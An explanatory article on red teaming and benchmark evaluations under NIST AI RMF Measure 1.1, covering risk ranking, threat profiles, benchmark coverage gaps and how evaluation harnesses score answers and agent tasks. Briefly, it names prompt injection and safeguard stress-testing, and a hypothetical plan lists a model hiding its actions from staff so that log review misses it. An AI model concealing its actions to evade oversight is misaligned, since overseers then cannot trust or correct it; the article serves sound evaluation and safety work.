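# Red teaming and benchmark capability evaluations under Measure 1.1 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

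## What Measure 1.1 asks for and how red teaming and benchmarks came to answer it

Red teaming and benchmark capability evaluation are two ways of testing an AI model for risk. A red team searches the model for harmful capabilities and weaknesses, often by acting as an attacker. A benchmark evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers by a fixed rule. Developers apply both to general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which can serve many tasks and be built into many products. Large language models are the most familiar example. In the United States, the voluntary guidance around the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) includes both practices under a short entry called Measure 1.1.

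The framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after a request for information and several public drafts and workshops. On its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST describes the framework as intended for voluntary use.

The framework divides AI risk management into four functions, summarised in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities. Map covers identifying risks in context, Measure covers rating how trustworthy a system is, and Manage covers deciding which risks to prioritise, avoid, mitigate or accept. Each function splits into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories.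 Measure 1.1 is the first subcategory of Measure 1, which covers choosing and using appropriate methods and metrics.

### The text of Measure 1.1

Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses ways of measuring the AI risks it has already listed, starting with the most significant, and properly records whatever it will not or cannot measure. The exact wording appears in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024). This companion to the framework, the Generative AI Profile, lists NIST's suggested actions for generative AI.

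For example, a bank might want to offer its customers a chat assistant built on another company's general-purpose model. During the Map function, its staff would list what could go wrong. The assistant could quote an interest rate the bank does not offer, reveal one customer's details to another, give worse service to customers with weak English, or help a fraudster write convincing letters in the bank's name.

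The first sentence of Measure 1.1 opens with "approaches and metrics for measurement of AI risks". An approach is a way of measuring a risk, such as a month of trial use by staff or a planned attack on the assistant. A metric is the result it produces, such as the share of questions about rates that the assistant answers with a wrong figure. The result need not be a number. In Measure 2.3, NIST accepts performance criteria that an organisation measures "qualitatively or quantitatively", and by the same reasoning a fraud specialist's written judgement of how a criminal could use the assistant would count as a result.

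Measure 1.1 applies to the risks "enumerated during the MAP function", so an organization lists its risks first and then chooses tests for them. A bank that starts with a well-known benchmark and then looks for a risk to which the score might be relevant has reversed this order. The drawback of starting from the list is that a risk nobody listed gets no metric. NIST partly addresses this by also suggesting red teaming under Map, to find failures that nobody foresaw. The same exercise can then add risks to the list and measure those already on it.

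Measure 1.1 also sets the order of work, "starting with the most significant AI risks", but it does not permit organisations to stop after the first one. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, so the bank may well put a leak of account details ahead of wrong opening hours, even if the assistant gets the opening hours wrong every day. For general-purpose models, Barrett and colleagues want organisations to weigh magnitude as well as likelihood, above all where the harm would be irreversible or catastrophic. They reason that these models are often more capable and more widely deployed than other kinds of AI.

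The second sentence covers risks and "trustworthiness characteristics" that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The characteristics are the qualities NIST looks for in an AI system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. "Will not" would apply if the bank could study how well the assistant serves blind customers but decided that it lacked the money. The bank has no good way of measuring what happens if most banks come to rely on the same model and all fail in the same way on the same day, so "cannot" applies there. NIST calls this kind of dependence an "algorithmic monoculture" and concedes that risks across a whole ecosystem are difficult to estimate precisely with current methods.

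This second sentence is easy to skip, but it probably matters as much as the first. A table of test results leaves out both the risks that nobody measured and the risks that testers looked for but didn't find, so readers can tell them apart only if there is a written record of what wasn't measured.

The two sentences of Measure 1.1 don't mention red teaming or benchmarks. They describe an outcome the organisation should reach and leave the means open, so customer surveys, incident statistics or a review of transcripts could all serve. A company therefore cannot claim to have met the measure just because it ran a red-team exercise. If the exercise dealt with a minor risk, and the company kept no record of the risks it left out, it would have satisfied neither sentence.

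### Four terms, and the difference between a model and a system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes scores comparable. The theory part of a driving test is an everyday example, because all candidates answer the same kind of questions and need the same mark to pass.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, it might establish that a model can write working attack software without showing how often it does so for ordinary users or how much damage results. Benchmarks are one way to evaluate capabilities, but developers also use them for other purposes, such as measuring bias in a model's answers.

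Red teaming is a structured search, by people or programs, for harmful capabilities, failures and vulnerabilities. It differs from a benchmark mainly in that testers can change their approach when an attempt fails. NIST gives two overlapping descriptions in its Generative AI Profile. The first describes a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs. The second adds two aims, to learn how bad outcomes could come about and to "stress test safeguards".

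A safeguard is a measure meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle is a safeguard that makes the tablets harder to reach but leaves them just as strong. Similarly, a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so capabilities and safeguards need separate tests.

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The system around it is what people use, and it includes the model, its standing instructions, any filters, any connection to documents or other software, and the screen where the answers appear. The bank's chat assistant is a system, and the model inside it is the supplier's. NIST places risks at the level of the model or system, the particular use, and the wider ecosystem beyond any one organisation. It also warns that a step that reduces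 a risk at one level may not reduce it at another.

The same distinction applies to test results. The bank cannot learn from the supplier's benchmark score for the model whether its assistant will open the wrong customer's account, because the bank itself built the link to the accounts. A red team that attacks the finished assistant may also find nothing because a filter stopped every attempt, and the bank would be wrong to conclude that the underlying model lacks the capability.

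### How the Berkeley Profile brings in both practices

A NIST profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. Outside bodies also write profiles, and the one that ties red teaming and benchmarks to Measure 1.1 comes from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Barrett and colleagues published version 1.0 of this Berkeley Profile in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. They wrote it mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art general-purpose models, but also for evaluators, regulators and companies that build on such models. Version 1.1 added resources for "red-teaming and benchmark capability evaluations" under Measure 1.1. It also changed most references to general-purpose "systems" to refer to models instead, reflecting a stronger focus on the upstream product.

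The Profile includes red teaming among its high-priority steps but has no separate step for benchmarks. Barrett and colleagues list nine such steps as the minimum they expect of anyone who uses the Profile, and two of them refer to Measure 1.1. The first is to use red teams and adversarial testing, "as part of extensive interaction" with a model, to identify dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and other emergent properties. The second is to track important risks, such as data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in training data) and badly specified objectives, even if nobody can yet measure them.

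The word "emergent" may explain the difference. A benchmark can only test for abilities its writers thought of, whereas a red team can also investigate unexpected ones. Elsewhere in the Profile, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers check for unplanned capabilities and revisit earlier risk-management steps when they find any.

The second of those steps goes further than the documentation clause of Measure 1.1. Under NIST's text an organisation could record an unmeasured risk once and file the record away, but tracking requires it to return to the risk. Tracking also keeps organisations from dropping a risk from the programme because it has no metric, which matters because the risks without metrics may include the worst ones.

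Barrett and colleagues direct developers to the red-teaming guidance especially "during model training and testing". They recommend that a developer who scales a model up in stages, by adding computing power, data or size, repeat red teaming and other tests after each increase. They also want the high-priority steps to inform decisions on whether to proceed with major stages of development or deployment. Testing only the finished model would come too late for most of those decisions, because the developer would already have spent the money and might already have a dangerous model on its servers.

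The Profile generally assigns a risk assessment to an organisation that has enough information and capability to do it, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. In the bank's case, the supplier tests the model for dangerous capabilities and passes on what the bank could not find out for itself, and the bank tests its own assistant in its own setting. Barrett and colleagues also expect the bank to tell the supplier about any vulnerability or bias it discovers.

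### NIST's nine actions for generative AI

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, lists nine suggested actions under Measure 1.1, coded MS-1.1-001 to MS-1.1-009. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and provenance means the origin and history of a piece of content.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| MS-1.1-001 | Trace the origin and modification of digital content | Provenance |
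| MS-1.1-002 | Integrate tools that analyse provenance, check digital signatures, and detect data anomalies and patterns linked to misinformation | Provenance |
| MS-1.1-003 | Break results down by demographic group, to see whether provenance mechanisms work differently for different people | Provenance and bias |
| MS-1.1-004 | Develop metrics for judging structured public feedback exercises | Public feedback |
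| MS-1.1-005 | Evaluate new methods of measuring risk, including in provenance, offensive cyber operations and CBRN | New methods |
| MS-1.1-006 | Monitor whether outputs are equitable across groups; seek feedback from affected communities, through red teaming or otherwise | Bias, with red teaming as one means |
| MS-1.1-007 | Evaluate the quality of training data and the provenance of AI-generated content | Data and provenance |
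| MS-1.1-008 | Define the uses, capabilities and harms for which structured human feedback, such as red teaming, would help most | Where to aim red teaming |
| MS-1.1-009 | Track and document risks that defy quantitative measurement, and explain why | Unmeasured risks |

Five of the nine suggested actions mention provenance, although Measure 1.1 is a general entry on measuring risk. This is because NIST drew on a public working group that covered only four topics: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledges that the suggested actions mainly address those four. The list is therefore a poor guide to what Measure 1.1 covers in general, and an organisation could carry out all nine actions without measuring its own most significant risk.

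MS-1.1-006 and MS-1.1-008 mention red teaming by name. MS-1.1-004 includes it indirectly, because NIST counts red teaming as a form of structured public feedback, alongside field tests and methods such as focus groups. In MS-1.1-006 red teaming is a way to hear from affected communities, and in MS-1.1-008 the task is to decide where an exercise would be worth the effort. None of the three treats red teaming as a search for dangerous capabilities, as the Berkeley Profile does. The more adversarial uses come under other subcategories. Under Measure 2.7, NIST suggests red teaming to test for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and for abuse of a model to attack other systems. Under Measure 2.10, it suggests red teaming to test for leakage of training data.

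The word "benchmark" does not appear in any of the nine. Under Measure 2.3, NIST suggests considering a model's baseline benchmark scores before choosing it for further training or for connection to a document store. Under Measure 2.11, it suggests using benchmarks to quantify bias and hateful content, and says organisations should document the benchmarks' limitations, including any chance that test material found its way into the training data. Under Map 1.2, it suggests verifying that benchmarks represent the people who will use the system. These uses concern product selection and fairness, not dangerous capabilities.

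MS-1.1-009 is the action closest to the text of Measure 1.1, and it adds a useful requirement to explain why a risk is not measured. NIST's example reasons include technological limits and a lack of resources, which correspond roughly to the "cannot" and "will not" in Measure 1.1. The action refers to "all" generative AI risks, but NIST labels it with only one of its twelve risks, information integrity. A reader who filters the actions by risk to find those for CBRN would miss it.

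The two profiles differ partly because of their scope. NIST covered only risks with empirical evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Barrett and colleagues wrote the Berkeley Profile for developers of the most advanced models and put potential catastrophes near the top of their list. It is the better guide to Measure 1.1 for an organisation that trains such models. NIST's actions on bias, privacy and public feedback are more useful to a company like the bank, although most of them are listed outside Measure 1.1.

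### Where the framework stands now

In June 2026, NIST's page for the framework carried a one-line notice, "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", with no date or draft. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a post on a compliance website, traces the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and reports that certain language will be removed while the four functions stay. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department in February 2026, as it prepared "targeted modifications". They urged officials to preserve the core structure and pointed out that companies had invested heavily in using it.

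NIST does not appear to have published a draft of a revised framework by late November 2026, so the 2023 wording of Measure 1.1 is still the one to use. Its substance will probably survive a revision, because both accounts describe edits within the existing structure and the measure's two sentences name no particular kind of risk that an editor might want to remove. But this is an inference from secondhand reports, and NIST could still renumber or reword the entry.

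ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST body that evaluates advanced models, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The framework is still called the AI Risk Management Framework in NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026.

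NIST has put its newer thinking on measurement into separate documents. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations instead of using generic tests. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a third document, announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with a model than without it.

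## Choosing what to measure and with which method

Under Measure 1.1, an organisation starts with its most significant risks, but it must work out for itself how to turn each listed risk into a test. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025) describes that process more fully. A dual-use foundation model here is a general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

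The draft has seven objectives: identify misuse risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose these practices. The objectives on identifying and measuring risk matter most when choosing tests. The draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it doesn't apply to a chat assistant that accidentally quotes the wrong interest rate. With small changes, the same steps also work for accidents.

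### Ranking the risks

NIST asks developers to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, counting only the risk that the model adds. If a fraudster can already find convincing letters with a search engine, a model that writes similar ones adds little risk, although it may let him write far more of them. Developers should also consider how many people would want to cause the harm and what obstacles they would face, such as controls on the sale of materials.

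For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests judging scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much difference a model makes to the particular actor, and how likely it is to help that actor past a specific barrier. A scenario with severe harm can therefore rank lower if the model makes little difference. For example, a professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little from a model's advice, whereas a small untrained group might gain a lot.

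A common method is to rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, which can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a routine failure has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a year and would cost $100,000, while a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance and would cost $10 billion. The routine failure might rate 4 × 2 = 8 and the catastrophe 1 × 5 = 5. But the routine failure's expected loss is $50,000 and the catastrophe's is $10 million, which is 200 times as much. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers consider making numerical estimates, for example of deaths, after using a rating scale, because the estimates can show differences of several orders of magnitude.

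The numbers will often be guesses. NIST acknowledges that there is little historical data with which to estimate a baseline for chemical and biological attacks. But a bad guess does not always change the ranking. If the chance of the catastrophe were really 0.01 per cent, its expected loss would still be $1 million, twenty times that of the routine failure.

### Stating who could cause the harm, and how

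"Cyber risk" is too vague to test, so NIST recommends a threat profile for each kind of misuse. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the resulting harm.

A criminal gang that wants to hold a hospital's computers to ransom has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write a program that exploits it, spread through the network, encrypt the files and collect the money. A language model might help with the first two steps, but would probably help less with collecting the money. The capability to test is therefore finding and exploiting software flaws, and a quiz on computer security would be a poor substitute. It probably makes sense to concentrate on the tasks where such gangs now fail, since help with something they can already do changes little.

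The choice of test also depends on who might misuse the model. NIST points out that a criminal organisation and a state might use the same automated search for flaws in different ways, so each needs its own profile. The criminal organisation might have ordinary paid access to the model, whereas the state might steal the model and retrain it. A test with ordinary access would be realistic for the criminal organisation but too weak for the state.

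NIST wants developers to write these profiles before they train the model, so they have to forecast its abilities from proxy models, which are models already in use with similar capabilities. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, measuring that risk in the new model becomes a priority.

An accident has no malicious actor, so the profile describes the circumstances instead. For example, a customer asks the bank's assistant for a savings rate, the assistant states one that appears nowhere in the bank's documents, and the customer moves her money. The bank needs to measure how often the assistant gets ordinary customers' questions wrong, which is a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do. A capability evaluation would miss the problem because the model may be able to quote the right rate.

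### Choosing a test

The next decision is how closely the test should resemble the harmful task. NIST describes five ways the two can be related. The closest is essentially the same task, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. A safe proxy is similarly difficult but not dangerous, such as having someone make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one. Testers can also use a single step of the harmful task, a different task that needs similar skills, or an easier task.

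Tests that closely resemble the real-world risk support stronger conclusions, but they cost more and can be dangerous to run. For biology, the cheapest option NIST describes is an automated benchmark of hundreds or thousands of questions. Evaluators can also ask the model for usable instructions and have specialists grade them, or let the specialists question the model directly. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. In the most expensive version, the participants work in a laboratory. NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment of the model alone, because they measure what people achieve.

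Easy tests are better for ruling out a capability than for confirming it. A model that cannot spot a security flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to find one in a hospital's network, but a model that passes this test may still be useless against the network. Developers can therefore start with easy tasks to show that a model is harmless, but these tasks won't show how much damage a stronger model could do.

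The threat profile also helps staff choose between a benchmark and a red team. If the same question will come up for every new version of a model, a benchmark gives scores that staff can compare across versions. If the attackers in the profile would first have to get around the model's refusals, the evaluation needs to test a safeguard, and NIST recommends red teaming for that.

### Cheap tests first

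Few organisations can afford an expert red team for every version of a model. *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes running cheap public benchmarks often and following up high scores with costly red teaming by experts. Under a similar NIST rule, developers can use automated or otherwise inexpensive tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but should move on to costlier, more precise tests if the results are worrying or inconclusive.

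Running benchmarks first saves money when some versions of a model are clearly too weak to need red teaming. Suppose a developer saves twenty versions during training, and each version costs $500 to benchmark and $200,000 to red team. If the first fifteen do no better than guessing on laboratory questions, the developer can benchmark all twenty for $10,000 and red team only the last five.

The rule works only if benchmark scores rise and fall with the dangerous capability. NIST warns that performance on one task may be unreliable evidence about another, even when the two look related, and that a worrying benchmark result may not hold up under realistic conditions. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary red-team exercise, but a false negative is worse because the experts never test a dangerous model that scores low.

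When a red team examines only the models that a benchmark flags, the benchmark limits how many dangerous models the process can catch. Let *b* be the chance that the benchmark flags a dangerous model, and *r* the chance that the red team then recognises the danger. The process catches the model with probability *b* × *r*. If *b* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9, this probability is 0.72, so 28 in 100 dangerous models get through. Even a perfect red team would miss 20 of those, because the benchmark never flags them for expert review. Lowering the score that triggers red teaming raises *b*, but also leads to more exercises on harmless models.

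A low score can understate the danger if the questions cover textbook knowledge when the danger lies in help with practical work, or if the testers tried less hard than an attacker would. NIST recommends that evaluators bring out a model's best performance and allow for any remaining gap between their effort and an attacker's. In chemistry and biology, it also advises them to err on the side of caution when tests disagree.

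Developers can also compare a new model with one that testers have studied in more depth. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis". Model B scores significantly lower than A on questions about laboratory problems, so its developer concludes that B's risk is manageable. As written, this inference is weak, because B could score well below a dangerous model and still be dangerous. The inference would be much stronger if the studies had found that A gives little help, and the wording may be a mistake.

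Easy benchmarks are also much less useful than they were for ruling out dangerous capabilities in the best models. NIST noted in January 2025 that state-of-the-art models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than chemical or biological misuse. Developers of the most advanced models will therefore often need expert testing even after running the cheap tests, so the staged rule saves more for developers of weaker models. Barrett and colleagues recommend red teaming after each increase in scale, which gives some protection if a cheap test has missed something.

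### What well-known benchmarks leave out

The staged rule cannot work for a risk that the benchmarks have no questions about. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well prominent benchmarks cover the risks that concern European regulators, using the 13 capabilities and nine propensities listed in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. From these they chose MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts, which brought the total across all six benchmarks to 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini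 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with every category it appeared to test.

The average share in the table is the mean of a category's shares in the six benchmarks, so that MMLU's 115,700 questions do not dominate the average. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a question can have several labels.

| Category | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
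| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Processing images, sound and other data | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
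| Evading human oversight; self-replication or self-improvement; automated AI research; collusion with other AI; conflict with other AI | 0 | 0% |

A developer could run all six benchmarks, nearly 200,000 questions in total, without testing whether its model can evade oversight or copy itself. Some of the large question counts also overstate what the benchmarks cover. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of MMLU's "hallucination" questions are ordinary factual ones, where Gemini treated a wrong answer as a hallucination. Many questions categorized under images and sound only describe a picture in words.

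The labels are less certain than such exact counts suggest. Prandi and colleagues chose a judge by comparing three language models with human experts on 597 questions. Gemini agreed with the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Those are good values, but they mainly reflect the common categories. If only 17 questions in the whole collection concern CBRN, a sample of 597 would probably contain none. Even if Gemini had overlooked 300 more, the sample would have contained only about one of them. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are large enough to remain despite such errors. This is probably right for the overall pattern, since a few hundred extra questions would still be a tiny share of the collection, but the exact zeros are less reliable.

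The share for harmful use of capabilities looks like a labelling artefact. Gemini put 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in that category and the same number under hallucination. The exam consists of hard academic questions, and three quarters of them seem unlikely to test whether a model tends to do harm. Gemini may have given the same questions both labels. Prandi and colleagues instead take the figure as a sign that the exam's designers were anticipating new risks.

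The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, which may have lowered the counts for tool use and AI research. They also left out a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it, and they did not examine confidential evaluations. Barrett and colleagues list public benchmarks aimed at hazards, including WMDP, which uses questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The study by Prandi and colleagues is therefore good evidence that well-known benchmarks are no substitute for tests chosen by risk, but much weaker evidence that suitable tests don't exist.

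### Building a tailored assessment

When no existing test fits, an organisation has to build one. NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method for this. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation starts from its own objectives and ends with an assessment made up of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

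For instance, the bank might want to measure how accurately the assistant states prices. Staff could pose as customers for a week, and a program could compare every rate the assistant quotes with the bank's price list. On a plain reading of the terms, the week of trials would be an Event and the program a Tool, and both would supply data for a Block on accurate prices.

The bank would probably find this method more useful than AI 800-1, which starts from a malicious actor and a highly capable model. NIST intends the TEVV-Athlon for many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents, and for judging both whether a system meets an organisation's goals and what harm it does. However, the bank cannot compare the result of a tailored assessment with other companies' scores unless they run the same assessment.

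Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. NIST asked for input on the draft's definitions and scope, among other things, so the terms may change. In an outline for a separate standard on AI testing, NIST said it did not expect to prescribe specific methods because AI and testing methods were changing so quickly.

### Recording what remains unmeasured

Where it is not yet feasible to quantify a risk, Barrett and colleagues suggest qualitative methods such as red teaming, human rights impact assessments and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A risk belongs on the list of unmeasured risks only after the organisation has considered these methods too.

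Barrett and colleagues, drawing on a NIST playbook for the framework, also recommend documenting any metric the organisation considered but did not use. Without this record, a new team member may repeat the search or assume that nobody considered those metrics.

A useful entry for an unmeasured risk would describe the test that could settle the question, what prevents the organisation from running it, what staff are watching in the meantime, who is responsible and when they will review it. Most measured risks need an entry too, because a test usually covers only part of the threat profile. For example, questions about laboratory methods don't measure the practical work.

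### A measurement plan for four risks

In this hypothetical example, a small company is about to train a general-purpose model that can carry out long tasks on a computer. The company will sell the model through an online service. Its staff have identified four risks and ranked them by expected harm.

| Risk, by rank | Who and how | What to measure | Tests | Unmeasured, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
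| 1. Making a dangerous pathogen | A small untrained group asks for help with failed laboratory work | Ability to find faults in laboratory procedures | Public biology benchmark on every saved version; if a score comes near that of the company's last model, biologists question the new one | Practical laboratory work: too expensive |
| 2. Evading human oversight | The model hides its actions from staff during a long task | Ability and tendency to conceal actions | None | The whole risk: no test the company trusts, and no staff to build one. The head of safety reads samples of activity logs weekly and reviews the entry in three months |
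| 3. Ransom attack on a hospital | A gang with ordinary paid access finds and exploits a software flaw | Ability to find and exploit flaws | Short hacking puzzles on every saved version; if the model solves more than a few, experts use it against a copy of a hospital network | Attacks that take months: no time before release |
| 4. Wrong medicine doses | No attacker; a patient trusts an invented dose | How often a stated dose contradicts official guidance | 500 questions written with pharmacists, run on the finished service | Whether patients act on the answers: needs a study of users |

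The trigger for the first risk makes sense only if biologists have already examined the company's last model and found that it gave little help. If they never examined it, or found it dangerous, a lower score for the new model would not be reassuring. The fourth risk doesn't need a more expensive second stage to establish how often the doses are wrong, because the cheap test already measures this on the service that patients will use.

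The second risk keeps its rank although the company has no test for it, because staff ranked the risks before they looked for tests. If they had started with the available benchmarks, they might have left this risk out and moved the hospital attack up to second place. The reason in the last column is also partly financial, since the company could pay an outside evaluator to design a test. Staff should state this in the entry instead of presenting the risk as impossible to measure. Reading the logs is only a stopgap, because a model that was good at hiding its actions would leave nothing suspicious in them. Several weeks without suspicious activity in the logs would therefore be poor evidence that the risk is low.

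## How a benchmark capability evaluation is run

The company in the last example tests every saved version of its model on a public biology benchmark. A run like this repeats the same short procedure for hundreds or thousands of questions, so following one question shows how the score is produced.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose one item reads: "A technician dissolves 4 grams of sodium hydroxide (40 grams per mole) in water to make half a litre of solution. What is its concentration in moles per litre?" The options are (A) 0.05, (B) 0.1, (C) 0.2 and (D) 8. The benchmark's data file holds the question, the options and the answer key, C.

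The harness, the software that surrounds the model during a test, turns this record into a prompt. It adds an instruction, such as to reason first and end with a single letter, and sometimes a few solved examples. More than one prompt format is reasonable. In the lettered style, the prompt shows all four options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze style, the prompt shows only the question, and the harness checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

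The choice of style can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tried both styles on a set of science questions. Mistral-7B scored 50.1 per cent in the cloze style and 72.4 per cent with letters. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2 to 25.9 per cent, which is about what guessing would give. Mistral's lead over Falcon was therefore 9.9 points in the cloze style and 46.5 with letters. A score is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it, although newer models probably cope better with lettered options than these small models from 2023.

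The harness then sends the prompt to the model along with some settings. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how often it draws an unlikely token. Answers to the same question can therefore differ between attempts. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says they can differ even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's servers batch requests. Evaluators therefore often ask each question several times.

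Suppose the model answers the question five times. Three answers end in C. One ends in B because the model did not divide by the volume. The fifth concludes "0.2 moles per litre" but gives no letter. The harness searches each answer for a letter and compares it with the key. It marks the fifth answer wrong unless someone has written a rule for answers without a letter.

The evaluators now need one score for the question. The mean over the five attempts is 0.6. A majority vote gives 1, since C is the most common answer. A third rule, pass@k, gives credit if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so pass@5 is also 1. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected value of pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

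The right way to score repeated attempts depends on who is using the model. A criminal can try ten versions of an attack program and see which one works, so pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is a fair measure of the help he gets. A patient who reads one answer about a medicine dose can't tell whether it is right, so the mean score across attempts is a better measure.

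Next the harness averages the scores, either over questions or over subjects. If a benchmark has 900 chemistry questions and 100 on laboratory safety, and the model answers 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second correctly, the average over questions is 76 per cent and the average over subjects is 60 per cent. Biderman and colleagues found that the choice of average changes MMLU scores by several percentage points, and that developers often don't say which one they used.

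The report should therefore describe how the test was run, as well as give the final percentage and its margin of error. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code, the prompt template and the sampling and scoring settings, and to keep full logs. Without these records, the company could not tell whether version 13 scored higher than version 12 because the model improved or because somebody had edited the prompt.

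### When the item is a long task for an agent

An agent is a model that works in a loop and uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. The hacking puzzles in the company's plan are tasks for an agent. In a typical puzzle, the agent must break into a deliberately insecure computer and find a secret string of characters.

The record for this item contains a virtual computer as well as the instructions and the secret string. The harness starts the computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent should not be able to reach anything outside it. The model replies to the instructions with a command, the harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model replies with another command. This continues until the model submits a string or reaches a limit. An item can take hundreds of exchanges.

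Scoring only requires checking whether the string matches, but reaching the string is difficult because it takes many steps. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ends the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 61 per cent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes about 36 per cent. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the true effect is smaller, but a slightly better tool or a clearer instruction can still change the final score a great deal.

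The harness also has to shorten or summarise earlier steps when the record of a long task exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, and a poor summary can omit a password the agent needs. Evaluators also have to decide when to stop the agent, which can change the result. An agent that needs $20 to solve a puzzle fails if the budget is $5. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group concerned with standards for AI agents, commends NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations for treating the scaffolding (the software that coordinates the agent), budgets of tokens, time and money, and stopping conditions as settings that evaluators must choose.

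Whether to give the agent internet access is a harder choice. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that CAISI calls this choice particularly consequential because an agent may look up the answer. But a real attacker has internet access, so a test without it may be too hard. A sensible compromise might be to give the agent saved copies of technical manuals that don't include solutions to the puzzles.

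Cost limits how much evidence a team can gather. Asking 1,000 questions five times each costs $50 at one cent per answer. Running 50 agent tasks five times each costs $5,000 at $20 per attempt, and the resulting score is much less precise.

### Scoring the answers

Automatic scoring is difficult because people can express one idea in many different words, and the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which the evaluators are trying to test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Each scoring method avoids it in a different way and produces its own kind of error.

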